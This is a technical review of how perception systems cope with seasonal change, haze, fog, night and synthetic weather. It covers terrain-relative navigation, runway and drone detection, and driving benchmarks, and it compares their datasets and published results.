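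For cars, the University of Toronto has the longest-running effort. *Boreas* (2022) consists mainly of drives along one route near the university from November 2020 to November 2021, recorded with camera, lidar and radar. In *Boreas Road Trip*, Lisus, Papais and colleagues (2026) extended it to nine routes and 643 km, driving each route about six times between December 2024 and September 2025. They drove the farm route on two days a month apart, between which the vegetation and roadside machinery changed substantially. A dataset with one recording per season would miss such a fast change. Lisus and colleagues expect it to make localisation significantly harder, because vegetation and machinery make up much of what the sensors can detect there. Half of the farm drives also followed another car to raise dust, so a fair comparison has to keep the dusty drives separate.

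*Road Similarity-Based BEV-Satellite Image Matching for UGV Localization* (2025) reports tests of a ground vehicle that turned its camera view into an overhead picture and matched its colours to a satellite map. The error in the vehicle's estimated path was 8.39 m in summer and 18.58 m in winter. When the researchers converted both pictures into maps of how much each spot resembles road and matched those instead, the winter error fell to 3.83 m. The drives total only 5.2 km. There is no summer figure for the second method, so it isn't clear how much of a seasonal gap remains.

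### Navigating by a map from another season

An aircraft that loses satellite positioning, for instance because of jamming, can fall back on inertial sensors, but their errors accumulate. *Terrain-relative navigation* corrects them by comparing the ground below with a stored map. The older form compares measured ground heights with an elevation database, and *Verification of Vision-Based Terrain-Referenced Navigation Using the Iterative Closest Point Algorithm* traces it to cruise missiles of the 1970s. Altimeter readings of hills do not change with the seasons, but Lee (2024), in *Learning-Based Perception for Robotics in Suboptimal Data Landscapes*, notes that matching heights is less accurate than matching images and works poorly at low altitude or over flat land. The visual form compares a camera image with aerial or satellite photographs. *General Place Recognition Survey* (2024) notes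 that these photographs were often taken years earlier.

A common way to match the two is *normalized cross-correlation* (NCC). The computer slides the camera image T₁ over the map and, at each position, compares it with the patch T₂ underneath:

NCC = (1 / nσ₁σ₂) · Σ (T₁ − μ₁)(T₂ − μ₂)

The sum runs over the n pixels, μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean brightnesses of the two images, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. A score of 1 means the patterns agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The aircraft takes the position with the highest score as its location.

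Subtracting the means and dividing by the standard deviations keeps the score from changing on a uniformly darker or hazier day, but not when bright and dark areas swap. For example, a pale road may be brighter than the dark crops around it in summer, but darker than the surrounding snow once it is ploughed in winter. If the image contained only those two surfaces, the score at the correct position would drop from 1 to −1, the lowest possible value, and the computer would choose a different position. Leaf fall and long winter shadows cause similar failures, with less complete reversals of brightness.

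### A transform that removes the season

Fragoso, Lee, McCoy and Chung published a remedy in *Science Robotics* in 2021, which Lee's thesis reprints. They kept the matching formula and put a neural network in front of it. The network is a U-Net, which here turns an image into a greyscale image of the same size. The team trained it on public aerial photographs of the same ground in two seasons, already aligned with each other. The same network transforms both photographs, and training pushes the NCC between the results towards 1 when the patches show the same ground and towards 0 when they don't. Without the mismatched pairs, the network could get a perfect result by erasing everything. Nobody has to label the images, because their alignment shows which patches match.

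The data came from Connecticut (3,638 image pairs, with and without leaves) and the Rocky Mountains (90 pairs of larger images, in summer and under snow). In each test, the computer had to find a 300-pixel square from one season in the image from the other, at a location absent from the training data. An answer counted as correct if its IoU with the true square was at least 0.9, which in Connecticut allows a sideways error of just under 10 m. Matching plain greyscale images succeeded in 50% of attempts in Connecticut and 66% in the Rockies. With the transform, the success rates rose to 92% and 96%.

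The network needed training images of similar land. It did poorly in the Rockies when trained only on Connecticut, and vice versa. But adding Rockies images to the Connecticut training set raised the rate in Connecticut from 83% to 92%, mainly because the network learned from them to work without buildings and roads.

Lee also describes a simulated 36 km flight over wooded hills in Connecticut, with summer images matched to a map showing leafless trees. The table gives the position error that 50%, 90% and 95% of the 200 images stayed within. In the "tilted" rows, the aircraft's heading and angle were slightly off and hills distorted the view. The "overhead" rows don't have those distortions, so season is the main difficulty.

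| Images | 50% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, tilted | 40 m | 233 m | 262 m |
| Transformed, tilted | 14 m | 46 m | 115 m |
| Greyscale, overhead | 16 m | 228 m | 260 m |
| Transformed, overhead | 3 m | 7 m | 14 m |
| Random guess | 168 m | 241 m | 258 m |

The overhead greyscale row is the most informative. Half of those images were located to within 16 m, which is usable, but the worst tenth did about as badly as guessing. Because of the seasonal mismatch, a navigator that trusted every match would sometimes jump 200 m or more off course.

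It is therefore useful to know which matches to discard. Caltech's announcement of the work, *Deep learning makes visual terrain-relative navigation more practical*, claims that the system could identify the failing 8% in advance. The paper's figures for that kind of warning come from a different matcher, SIFT, which looks for distinctive points instead of comparing whole patches. With the transform, SIFT accepted 11% of the images from the simulated flight, with a median error of 14 m and no error above 76 m. Without it, SIFT accepted 53%, with a median error of 116 m. The transform made SIFT better at rejecting unreliable matches, but accepting 11% of 200 images gives only about one position every 1.6 km.

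The simulated flight used aerial photographs draped over a terrain model. The summer images and the leafless map both date from 2016, so the test includes a change of season but not the new buildings and felled woods that would also appear with a map several years old.

### Work since 2021

*Season-invariant GNSS-denied visual localization for UAVs* (2021) similarly trained its method only on satellite images from different times of year. The method beat six others in simulation and also located a real drone. Its successor, *LSVL* (2022), does not need the drone's approximate position in advance. On maps of up to 100 km², it located the drone with an error of 12.6 to 18.7 m after 23 to 44 updates, including when it compared a winter image with a summer one.

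In 2023 Lee and two colleagues tried to save storage by having a network pick out landmarks that stay recognizable across seasons. The aircraft then carries a short code for each landmark instead of the whole map. They used the Connecticut images, which have no snow, and left winter for later work. Two papers from 2026 deal with related problems. *Structure-Aware Matching for Robust UAV Thermal-to-Satellite Geo-Localization* concerns a change of sensor, from a thermal camera to a satellite photograph, and *SASGeo* is a proof of concept on synthetic data.

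### Detectors, segmenters and the length of a dataset

None of these experiments tests an object detector, and little of this carries over to finding cars and pedestrians. A system that only needs to know where it is benefits from ignoring whatever changes, and the transform learned to do that by removing vegetation and shadow. But a detector has to find people and vehicles, which are temporary. Even Larsson and colleagues, the only ones here to score labels, discarded pixel matches on people and vehicles because these move between drives. The drop in mIoU from season alone, in clear daylight with the camera and street unchanged, has not been measured. The Pittsburgh figures suggest it is several points, with wide uncertainty in either direction.

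A year of recording is probably the minimum, but it isn't enough, because it includes only one winter, which may be mild, and in most places only a few days of lying snow. When Fragoso and colleagues added the test area, photographed in a different summer, to the training set, the share of correct matches hardly changed, and at looser tolerances it fell slightly. They attributed this to the network overfitting to the single summer's leaves it had seen in each place. Aerial archives can fix the problem cheaply, because governments rephotograph the same land every few years. Road datasets have no such archive, so someone has to drive the route again, ideally every few weeks, given how quickly the Toronto farm route changed, and over more than one winter.

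## Runway and obstacle detection from aircraft in poor visibility

Terrain matching locates an aircraft on a map, but landing also requires a much more accurate position relative to one runway. Airliners can already land automatically using radio equipment on the ground. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025) point out in *LARD* that automatic landing is expensive to install and maintain and lowers the number of landings per hour, so crews use it only in bad weather. In good visibility, the pilot still has to see the runway. A camera and a neural network could do part of this work without equipment at the airport.

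### From an image to a position

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage method taken from the Swiss company Daedalean. First, a detector draws a box around the runway. The system then crops the image to that box, and a second network marks the runway's corners, and sometimes its edges. The last stage can be an ordinary geometric calculation called *Perspective-n-Point*, which uses the runway's real dimensions to compute the position and orientation from which a camera would see the corners at the marked pixels. This calculation needs at least three matched points.

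If the detector misses the runway, the later stages have no input and the aircraft gets no position. If the box cuts off a corner, the second network cannot find that corner. The most dangerous error is probably a box around the wrong runway. According to Bougacha and colleagues, airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic. If the detector picks the parallel runway, the other two stages can work perfectly and still return a precise position relative to the wrong runway.

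Distance also makes the second stage more sensitive to small errors. The images in *LARD 2.0* are 1,024 pixels square and cover 60° of view. From 6 km out on a normal 3° descent, a runway 45 m wide and 3 km long appears about 7 pixels wide and 16 tall. If the network places a near corner one pixel too far to the side, the apparent width changes by 15%, and a distance computed from that width changes by roughly 900 m. At 280 m from the start of the runway, the same error changes the distance by 2 m. A real system would use all four corners and average over many frames, but at long range each frame would still contain only a few pixels of runway.

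Close to the ground, the runway's near corners drop out of the bottom of the picture, which can leave fewer than the three points needed. In *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, a paper from Airbus and LMU Munich, Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026) found that only 77.7% of their 683 test images show three or more corners. A network that marks only corners supplied three usable ones in 71.3% of the images. When they trained the network to mark the four edges and the centreline as well, the share of images with three usable features rose to 99.3%.

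However, three features do not always fix a position. Fritsch and colleagues give the example of a network that finds only the left edge, the right edge and the centreline. These lines are parallel, so they look the same from any point along the runway and cannot be used to work out the distance to touchdown. Fog could produce this case just before landing, when the near edge is already below the picture and the far edge is still hidden.

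### Haze over six kilometres

A landing system looks for a runway kilometres away, so much thinner haze can obscure the runway than would obscure a pedestrian tens of metres from a driver. In the scattering model, a runway 6 km away keeps 17% of its contrast when visibility is 10 km, which most drivers would call clear, and 3% when visibility is 5 km.

In fog with a visibility of 300 m, the start of the runway has less than 5% of its contrast until the aircraft is 300 m away. At a typical approach speed of 70 metres per second, the aircraft crosses it about four seconds later. More training would not let a network find an unlit runway much earlier in an ordinary camera image. Runway lights can be visible from further away than painted concrete, especially at night, so a network can detect a lit runway earlier.

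### Two datasets restricted to clear daylight

Ducoffe and colleagues first released the LARD dataset in 2023 because they knew of no public set of runway images taken from an approaching aircraft. Its 14,433 training images are views of 32 runways at 16 airports, generated with Google Earth Studio. The test set has 2,221 generated views of runways at 40 airports and 103 hand-labelled frames from videos of real landings. Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) report in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* that LARD has 1,800 real images, which may come from a later release.

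The main task in LARD assumes clear daylight, without cloud or precipitation. Ducoffe and colleagues cite aviation authorities as saying that most non-commercial aeroplane accidents happen during landing in good weather, often because of errors of perception. A system that worked only on clear days could therefore still prevent some of these accidents.

LARD 2.0 has about 110,000 images from five generators. Three (Google Earth Studio, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) use satellite imagery, and two (X-Plane and Microsoft's Flight Simulator) are flight simulators. Bougacha and colleagues began with the world's 300 busiest airports and kept the 260 with usable imagery. They reserved about half of the airports for testing, so that a detector cannot score well by memorizing the airports in its training data.

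Bougacha and colleagues define the operational design domain (ODD) as an aircraft between 6,000 m and 280 m from the start of the runway, within 3° of the centreline, and on a descent path between 1.8° and 5.2°. Its roll may reach 30° far from the runway but only 10° near it. The ODD permits only optimal weather. They kept that restriction because some of their generators cannot produce night or bad weather, and they leave both to future work with the flight simulators.

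A detector can still find runways when the aircraft is slightly outside the operational design domain (ODD). Bougacha and colleagues labelled 8,178 test runways that the aircraft was approaching from just outside the ODD. A detector trained only on runways inside the ODD found 4,632 of them, and one trained on both kinds found 7,808. The second detector had lower average precision on the strict ODD (62.7% against 69.7%), mainly because that score counts detections of runways outside the ODD as false alarms. Without that penalty, the two detectors' scores differed by about one percentage point.

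### Changing only the simulator

LARD 2.0 usefully tests domain shift without varying the weather. All five image generators rendered the same runways from the same positions in clear daylight, so the images differ mainly in how each generator renders the ground. Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven copies of one YOLO detector: five on images from a single generator each, five on images from all generators but one, and one on images from all five.

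The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane's test images and poorly on those from every other source. Detectors trained on Bing Maps and ArcGIS, which both drape flat satellite photographs over the terrain, worked reasonably well on each other's images and less well on Flight Simulator's. The best detector trained on a single source used Google Earth Studio, which adds three-dimensional buildings to satellite imagery. The detector trained on all five sources had the best average. It had about five times as many training images, which may explain part of its lead. The number of images cannot explain why the X-Plane detector did poorly on other sources, because the single-source training sets are similar in size.

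Researchers who simulate fog or darkness in one program therefore measure the effect of that program's look along with the effect of the weather. How much this matters for real images is less clear, because the benchmark compares generators only with one another. Chigot and colleagues found that a detector trained on 10,000 X-Plane daytime images scored 59.0% on real daytime approaches, against 58.6% for one trained on real images. The real training set was small and repetitive, with 1,000 images from 19 airports, and both detectors started from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. Even so, the result suggests that X-Plane images are more useful for real approaches than the comparison between generators implies.

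### Night, measured on real approaches

Chigot and colleagues, from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, also report one of the few public results for a real adverse condition, night. They tested Faster R-CNN detectors on 200 daytime and 200 night images from the same eight American airports, which were not in the training data. No detector was trained on real night images. The simulated set had 5,000 daytime and 5,000 night images from X-Plane, covering 199 airports. Scores are average precision over the ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

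| Training images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, daytime only | 58.6% | 15.2% |
| Simulated, day and night | 57.6% | 43.2% |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.8% | 43.4% |
| Both, in equal numbers at each training step | 64.7% | 42.0% |
| Both, in equal numbers, with matched features | 67.5% | 43.8% |

The last method adds a penalty when the network represents real and simulated runways differently. It beats random mixing by less than a point, a difference too small to mean much on 200 images.

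The detector trained on real daytime images lost 74% of its score at night. Road detectors tested by day and night with the same camera lost between 13% and 25%, but they were scored on AP50, which is more lenient. The stricter thresholds and small training set in the runway test probably account for some of the difference. Runways also change more than cars do after dark, when the pale strip with painted markings becomes rows of lamps on a black background. The lamps outline the runway clearly enough for pilots, so most of the loss seems to come from unfamiliar appearance. Detectors trained with simulated night images scored above 40%, which supports this explanation.

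Chigot and colleagues did not report a night score for a detector trained on simulated daytime images alone, so some of the 28 points gained at night may come from training on 199 airports instead of 19. Adding simulated daytime images to the real ones gained 6.7 points by day. If the extra airports helped about as much at night, the simulated darkness accounts for most of the night gain.

Detectors trained on both real and simulated images still show a gap of more than 20 points between day and night. Part of the gap could come from differences between X-Plane's nights and real ones, and part from information missing in night images. A supervised reference trained on real night images would help separate the two causes, but there isn't one. The labels may also add noise, because the team computed them from GPS positions, and Chigot and colleagues warn that miscalibration or cloud can make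 them wrong.

### Fog, rain and snow

Several other collections go beyond clear daylight. *BARS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a set for segmenting runways and their markings. *Vision-Language Modeling with Regularized Spatial Transformer Networks for All Weather Crosswind Landing* (Pal, Singh and colleagues, 2024), from the aerospace company Honeywell, introduced the AIRLAD set. The table compares them with the two Airbus collections of real images. For Chigot and colleagues, it counts only the real images.

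| Collection | Images | Real? | Airports | Adverse conditions | Scores by condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (BARS) | 10,256 | No | About 40 | Low light, night, overcast | No |
| Pal and colleagues (AIRLAD) | 19,020 | No | 1 | Rain, fog, snow | No |
| Fritsch and colleagues | 8,125 | Yes | 115 | Night, various weather | No |
| Chigot and colleagues | 1,400 | Yes | 27 | Night | Yes |

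BARS has no fog or haze, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the simulator. The best of the eleven segmenters they tested reached an average precision of 77.4%, with 98.4% on large objects and 67.8% on small ones, so distance lowers precision considerably even without fog or haze. They labelled the painted threshold and aiming markings by day but not at night, when only the runway is lit. A night score on BARS would therefore cover an easier task than a daytime score.

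AIRLAD is the only one of these sets with separate fog, rain and snow sequences, but it has just three and a half minutes of simulated video per condition, all at Atlanta. Pal and colleagues report how detection changed when they tilted the images to imitate a crosswind landing, but not how it changed with fog, rain or snow. Without correction, mAP50 fell from 99% on upright images to 6% at a tilt of 15°. With their correction it was 46%.

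Pal and colleagues' system uses a network to remove the weather from the image, then shows the cleaned picture to the pilot. This is risky where fog has destroyed the information, because a network trained to produce clear runway images will tend to draw a plausible runway whether or not the pixels support one. All of AIRLAD's images come from Atlanta, so the test cannot show whether the network recovered the scene from the image or had memorized it. The only real photograph in the evaluation shows a clear day in Brazil, and Pal and colleagues added artificial weather to it.

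Fritsch and colleagues have the most realistic collection, with training images from 230 real approaches at 95 airports, by day and night and in various weather. They publish only pooled scores and keep the images confidential. They mention that night scenes are underrepresented in the training set, and show one night image in which the network found every visible edge.

Simulators could isolate the effect of weather. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PASS*, built one that replays the same approach in different light and weather at six runways, including Los Angeles, Innsbruck and Nice. They want a system that warns the crew when its position estimate is unreliable, in visibility as poor as CAT III, the category of instrument landing for the thickest fog. To model that reliability, they need to know how far the detected runway edges are from the true ones in each condition. Zhu and colleagues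 write that simulated data cannot replace validation on real flights. They had hoped to compare their images with controlled recordings of real approaches, but confidentiality limited their access, so they used LARD's real images and frames from YouTube.

None of these papers reports how well a network finds a runway in real fog, rain or snow. The closest evidence may be from LARD's real "edge cases", which include difficult weather and light. According to Bougacha and colleagues, a later detector, YOLO-RWY, has a separate score on these cases, but because they mix conditions, the score doesn't identify which one caused a failure.

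### Flight tests

Companies have flown learned landing systems for years. Airbus tested automatic taxiing, take-off and landing in its ATTOL project and continued this work with a demonstrator called Dragonfly. Daedalean published research reports with the US Federal Aviation Administration and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on runway guidance for small aircraft and ways of assuring neural networks. Ducoffe and colleagues note that Daedalean disclosed neither its networks nor its training images.

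Bougacha and colleagues conclude from this work and later flight and simulator campaigns that landing by vision alone is technically feasible. They add that research teams typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator and rarely describe the operational design domain (ODD) in detail. Neither LARD paper cites flight-test results broken down by weather or time of day. Showing that landing is feasible on days when a company chose to fly is much weaker evidence than a known failure rate in haze, which outsiders cannot calculate without the recordings.

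### Drones in fog

In December 2018, drone sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport for 36 hours and forced airlines to cancel more than 1,000 flights. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) cites reports that dense fog and light precipitation made the cameras, including thermal ones, much less effective. Yet the main public datasets for spotting drones from the ground contain only clear-weather footage.

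Levy Birkental and colleagues added artificial fog to the colour videos in Anti-UAV300, a dataset of 318 pairs of colour and thermal videos recorded by day and night. They trained two YOLOv5m detectors, one on clear images and the other on a mixture of clear and foggy ones, and tested both at ten levels of fog. At the thickest level, the clear-trained detector's mAP, averaged over ten thresholds, was 96% lower than in clear air. Most of the fall came in the first half of the fog scale, largely because the detector missed drones or scored them with low confidence. Training with fog raised the score by up to 32 points and lowered the clear-weather score by 9.1%, but it did not prevent the collapse in the thickest fog. These results are consistent with unfamiliar appearance causing the early losses and missing information causing the later ones.

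The fog levels do not correspond to any visibility in metres. The videos have no distance measurements, so Levy Birkental and colleagues made the fog thickest at the centre of each picture and thinner towards the edges. The camera operators had kept the drones near the centre, so most drones were in the thickest fog. The labels came from the clear originals, so the detector was penalised for missing drones that nobody could have seen. Footage of real fog tends to have the opposite bias, because annotators leave out what they cannot see. The drones were also fairly large, with a median size of 93 pixels in the test set, so the results are weak evidence of how well the detector finds distant ones.

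Levy Birkental and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark by Munir and colleagues in which the best detector lost 50.6 points of mean average precision (mAP) in torrential rain and 77 points under strong motion blur. Training YOLOv5 on images with added weather effects recovered 35.4 points in severe rain.

Thermal cameras do not need daylight, but they still struggle with tiny targets and busy backgrounds. The best tracker scored 67.7% on Anti-UAV410, a thermal dataset, while the best score was 35.9% on CST Anti-UAV, which has more tiny drones and busier city backgrounds. Both datasets contain only clear weather, so weather does not explain the drop.

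### Looking down from a drone, and out for other aircraft

HazyDet is a dataset of 383,000 labelled objects seen from drones through real and simulated haze. The HazyDet paper also describes a detector whose features are adjusted according to estimated distance. According to Levy Birkental and colleagues, this detector beat its closest competitor by 1.5% mAP on the real hazy images. That figure compares two methods in haze, so it does not show how much haze reduces accuracy.

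Pilots also have to see other aircraft, which are small and far away. A light aircraft with an 11 m wingspan spans about 5 pixels at 2 km in a camera like LARD 2.0's, and in haze with a visibility of 5 km it keeps 30% of its contrast. Two such aircraft flying head-on at 50 metres per second each would cover that 2 km and meet in 20 seconds. The papers on runways and drones do not measure how reliably a network would spot the other aircraft in that time, in haze or at night.

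## Synthetic weather, fog chambers and test tracks

Recorded drives seldom isolate the effect of weather, because other conditions change with it. In the earlier comparisons, detectors sometimes scored higher in real fog than on clear days, probably because the foggy streets had less traffic. An experimenter can avoid this problem by keeping the scene fixed and changing only the weather, either in software or with real water, darkness and lamps. But the weather is then artificial, and a loss of accuracy in artificial fog is good evidence about driving only if real fog affects the same network in a similar way.

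### Fog added to clear photographs

Sakaridis and colleagues made *Foggy Cityscapes* from the clear street photographs of Cityscapes. Their scattering equation needs to know how far away each pixel is. Cityscapes has two photographs of each scene from cameras mounted side by side, and a near object shifts more between them than a distant one, which gives an estimate of distance. The estimates have holes and large errors, so the method repairs them before adding fog:

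1. It discards the distance at any pixel whose colour differs noticeably between the two photographs.
2. It divides the photograph into about 2,000 patches of similar colour and fits a flat surface to each patch that has enough good distances.
3. Each remaining patch takes over the surface of a nearby patch with a similar colour.
4. It calculates how much light gets through the fog at each pixel, smooths the result without blurring the edges of objects, and blends the pixel with the brightness of the fog.

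Nothing in the scene moves, so the original labels still apply. Sakaridis and colleagues made five versions, with visibilities of about 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 m.

The fog added to Cityscapes images is equally dense everywhere. The road stays dry, the headlamps stay off, the lens stays clean, and there is as much traffic as on a clear day. Most Cityscapes scenes have a clear sky, so adding fog leaves sharp shadows that real fog would remove. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore kept only the finely labelled scenes with an overcast sky and a plausible estimate of the fog's brightness. This left 550 of 3,475 scenes, including 52 of the 500 validation scenes.

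Later researchers often skip this filter. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Compatible Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Domain Object Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, tested detectors on all 500 validation scenes at three fog levels, a total of 1,500 foggy images. About nine in ten of those scenes had failed the original filter.

The measured loss depends heavily on the thickness of the fog. Three of the detectors that Zhang, Xiang and colleagues trained only on clear Cityscapes scored 62.8% to 65.8% mAP50 on clear images and 57.0% to 61.3% on Foggy Cityscapes, a loss of 4 to 6 points. The clear scores probably cover seven classes and the foggy ones eight, so the comparison is rough. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) reports results on Waymo driving images with added fog. In the thickest fog, recall was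 7.6%, and training a separate model for that level raised it to 23.2%. As with the fogged drone videos, some of the objects still missed may be invisible, since the labels come from clear images.

### Image corruptions and their lidar counterparts

Corruption benchmarks use simpler effects that can be applied without knowing how far away objects are. Hendrycks and Dietterich published the standard set in 2019, with 15 effects at five strengths. They include noise, blur and compression as well as snow, frost, fog and brightness. Applying them to Cityscapes gives *Cityscapes-C*.

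The fog effect lays a cloudy pattern over the whole picture. Unlike real fog, it does not hide distant objects more than near ones. The frost effect overlays a semi-transparent photograph of frost, and the brightness effect makes the picture lighter, so it is a poor imitation of night. The strength settings do not correspond to visibility in metres. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) contrasts these effects with physical simulations, in which the strength varies with distance, density or visibility.

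Accuracy drops sharply on these benchmarks. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested six segmenters that scored 77% to 79% mIoU on clear Cityscapes images but averaged 33% to 41% across the 15 effects in Cityscapes-C. Only four of those effects imitate weather or light, so the average mostly reflects other kinds of image damage.

Similar benchmarks exist for lidar segmenters, which assign a class to each measured point instead of each pixel. The *Robo3D* benchmark alters the points of two driving datasets, nuScenes and SemanticKITTI, to produce *nuScenes-C* and *SemanticKITTI-C*. It applies eight effects at three strengths, and three of the effects are weather: fog, wet ground and snow. In *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*, Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the unaltered data and tested them on both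 altered sets. The table gives the mIoU of four of these networks.

| Network | nuScenes, unaltered | Fog | Wet ground | Snow | SemanticKITTI, unaltered | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP-NeXt | 77.1% | 72.2% | 75.9% | 65.6% | 65.1% | 45.8% |
| FRNet | 75.1% | 71.2% | 74.1% | 66.5% | 66.0% | 50.6% |
| Cylinder3D | 76.1% | 59.9% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 63.2% | 37.1% |
| MinkowskiNet | 73.5% | 53.6% | 73.9% | 40.4% | 64.3% | 55.9% |

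The two benchmarks rank networks differently in fog. MinkowskiNet had the lowest fog score of the seven networks on nuScenes-C and the highest of the nine on SemanticKITTI-C. nuScenes was recorded with a 32-beam lidar and SemanticKITTI with a 64-beam one, and Abou Haidar and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the datasets to point density. A claim that a network is robust to fog may therefore hold for only one sensor, even in simulated fog.

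Wet ground hardly lowered any score on nuScenes-C. This result may understate how much rain affects a lidar, because none of the benchmark's eight effects simulates spray from other vehicles or water on the sensor's cover.

### Simulators and image generators

A driving simulator draws the whole scene from a 3D model, so researchers can replay the same traffic in any weather. *FogDrive* (2026) uses CARLA, an open driving simulator, to render about 660 scenes in clear air and at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m, with simulated camera, lidar and radar recordings. Detectors trained directly on foggy images did better than detectors given images that another network had first defogged. The usual measures of image quality did not predict how well a detector would do on the defogged images. Adding radar to camera and lidar improved results at every fog density, but the size of this benefit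 depends on how faithfully the simulator models each sensor in fog, including the echoes a real radar picks up from clutter.

CARLA can also change the height of the sun. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes tests on simulated scenes and real driving. Fog and a low sun had the largest effects, and the effects were greater for distant objects than for near ones. The tests measured how much several models disagreed. Disagreement is a useful warning sign, but it isn't a failure rate, because models can agree when they make the same mistake.

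Simulated images have a distinctive look, as the runway experiments showed, and image generators are an attempt to avoid it. They redraw a real photograph according to a written instruction, for example to add snow. The result can look more natural than a simulator's, but the experimenter has less control. The generator has no setting for visibility in metres, and it may move or erase a distant pedestrian while the dataset keeps the original label.

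The wording of the instruction matters too. *From Filters to VLMs* (2025) reports on generators used to remove fog before detection, rather than add it. A basic instruction made detection considerably worse on both synthetic and real fog, while a more carefully written one improved detection on both by similar amounts.

### Paired frames of real weather

The *WeatherProof* dataset pairs real frames of the same scene, one clear and one with rain, fog or snow, instead of using artificial weather. The two frames have nearly the same layout, so one set of labels works for both. According to *A Robust Semantic Segmentation Pipeline for the CVPR 2026 8th UG2+ Challenge* (Chai, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the dataset has about 174,000 images, including 26,200 for testing.

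Chai and colleagues trained a segmenter for a competition on the dataset. It scored 0.69 mIoU when trained on clear frames alone and 0.79 when they added unlabeled degraded frames. The gain suggests that unfamiliar appearance causes a good part of the loss of accuracy. They do not report a score on the clear frames, so the size of that loss can't be calculated from their results.

Their figures also give the same values for mIoU and the mean Dice score, another measure of overlap, so one of the two columns must be wrong. A class with an IoU of J has a Dice score of 2J/(1 + J), which is higher than J unless J is 0 or 1. An IoU of 0.69, for example, corresponds to a Dice score of about 0.82. If the printed figures are Dice scores, the mIoU rose from roughly 0.53 to 0.65.

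WeatherProof's ten classes include trees, buildings, roads, sky and several kinds of ground, but no vehicles or people, because objects that move between the paired frames can't share a label. The pairing also hides some effects of weather. If the clear frame was taken just after a shower, the road is wet in both frames, and the comparison measures only the effect of the falling rain.

### Chambers and tracks

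In a fog chamber, nozzles fill a closed hall with droplets until the measured visibility falls to the level experimenters want. Bijelic and colleagues measured lidar range in thick fog in such a chamber, and Zhang, Carballo and colleagues used a lamp in a weather chamber to produce the near-blindness from glare that they describe. The droplets are real, but the chambers are small. The one in Clermont-Ferrand run by Cerema, a French public research body, is about 30 m long. Over that distance, fog with a visibility of 100 m still leaves 41% of an object's contrast, so hiding something at the far end takes much thicker fog than drivers usually meet. The chamber is also too short for a car to approach at speed.

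Test tracks have room to test the whole car. In 2019 the American Automobile Association (AAA) drove four production cars towards a dummy of an adult crossing the road. By day, at 20 mph, the cars avoided a collision in 40% of runs. At night none of the systems detected or reacted to the dummy. In 2021 AAA tested automatic braking for a stopped car while a device sprayed water on the windscreen in front of the camera. The four models tested hit the target in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. The road stayed dry and no rain fell between the car and its target, so the experiment mainly measured the effect of water on the glass.

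The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates cars for American insurers, added a night test of pedestrian braking in 2022. On an unlit track, the car approaches a dummy at 12 and 25 mph when the dummy is crossing its path, and at 25 and 37 mph when the dummy represents a person walking along the road. Four of the first 23 models earned the top rating, and more than half earned the lowest passing grade or no credit.

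In another IIHS experiment, published in 2025, three cars approached a crossing dummy at 25 mph in the dark. The dummy wore either black clothes or clothes with reflective material, which makes a person easier for a driver to see. Two of the cars hit it in more than four-fifths of runs. The third hit it once, so the scene must have contained enough information to brake, at least for that car's sensors.

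Manufacturers publish little about the networks inside these cars, and a track test records whether a car braked but not why. If the car didn't brake, the network may have missed the dummy, or it may have detected it with a confidence below the braking threshold. A poor result at night therefore reflects the performance of the whole car and is only indirect evidence about its detector.

In April 2024 the US road-safety regulator issued a braking standard, FMVSS 127, that requires new light vehicles to brake for pedestrians by day and in darkness at up to 45 mph. The original compliance deadline was September 2029. The test procedure excludes rain, fog and driving towards a low sun, so a car could pass every test without its performance in those conditions being measured.

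### Whether synthetic losses match real ones

Testing the same models on synthetic and real weather shows whether both cause a similar loss of accuracy and whether the same models do best on each. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues trained four detectors on clear Cityscapes images and tested them, without adaptation, on the synthetic fog of Foggy Cityscapes and the real fog of ACDC. All four use DINO networks, which learned general image features from unlabelled pictures. Three also have an adapter, a small added module that supplies finer texture. The scores are mAP50.

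| Detector | Foggy Cityscapes | ACDC fog |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, largest version | 57.0% | 65.9% |
| DINOv2, base version, adapter | 59.9% | 72.4% |
| DINOv2, large version, adapter | 61.3% | 70.5% |
| DINOv3, base version, adapter | 59.5% | 73.3% |

Every detector scored 9 to 14 points higher in ACDC's real fog than on Foggy Cityscapes. The three that also have a clear Cityscapes score fell below it on Foggy Cityscapes but exceeded it on ACDC. As in the tests by Mahin and colleagues, the likely reason is that ACDC's foggy scenes are easier in other respects. They are probably emptier than those of Cityscapes, where Sakaridis and colleagues count about 12 vehicles and 7 people per image. ACDC's fog test also has only 100 images. The Foggy Cityscapes loss is the better estimate of what uniform fog does to a fixed scene, but it cannot be used to predict a score on real foggy roads.

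The ranking did not carry over much better. Of the six pairs of detectors, three kept their order and three swapped. The three that kept it all include the largest DINOv2, which came last both times. Differences of a point or two on 100 images could be chance, so the synthetic test seems to have identified the weakest detector without reliably ranking the other three.

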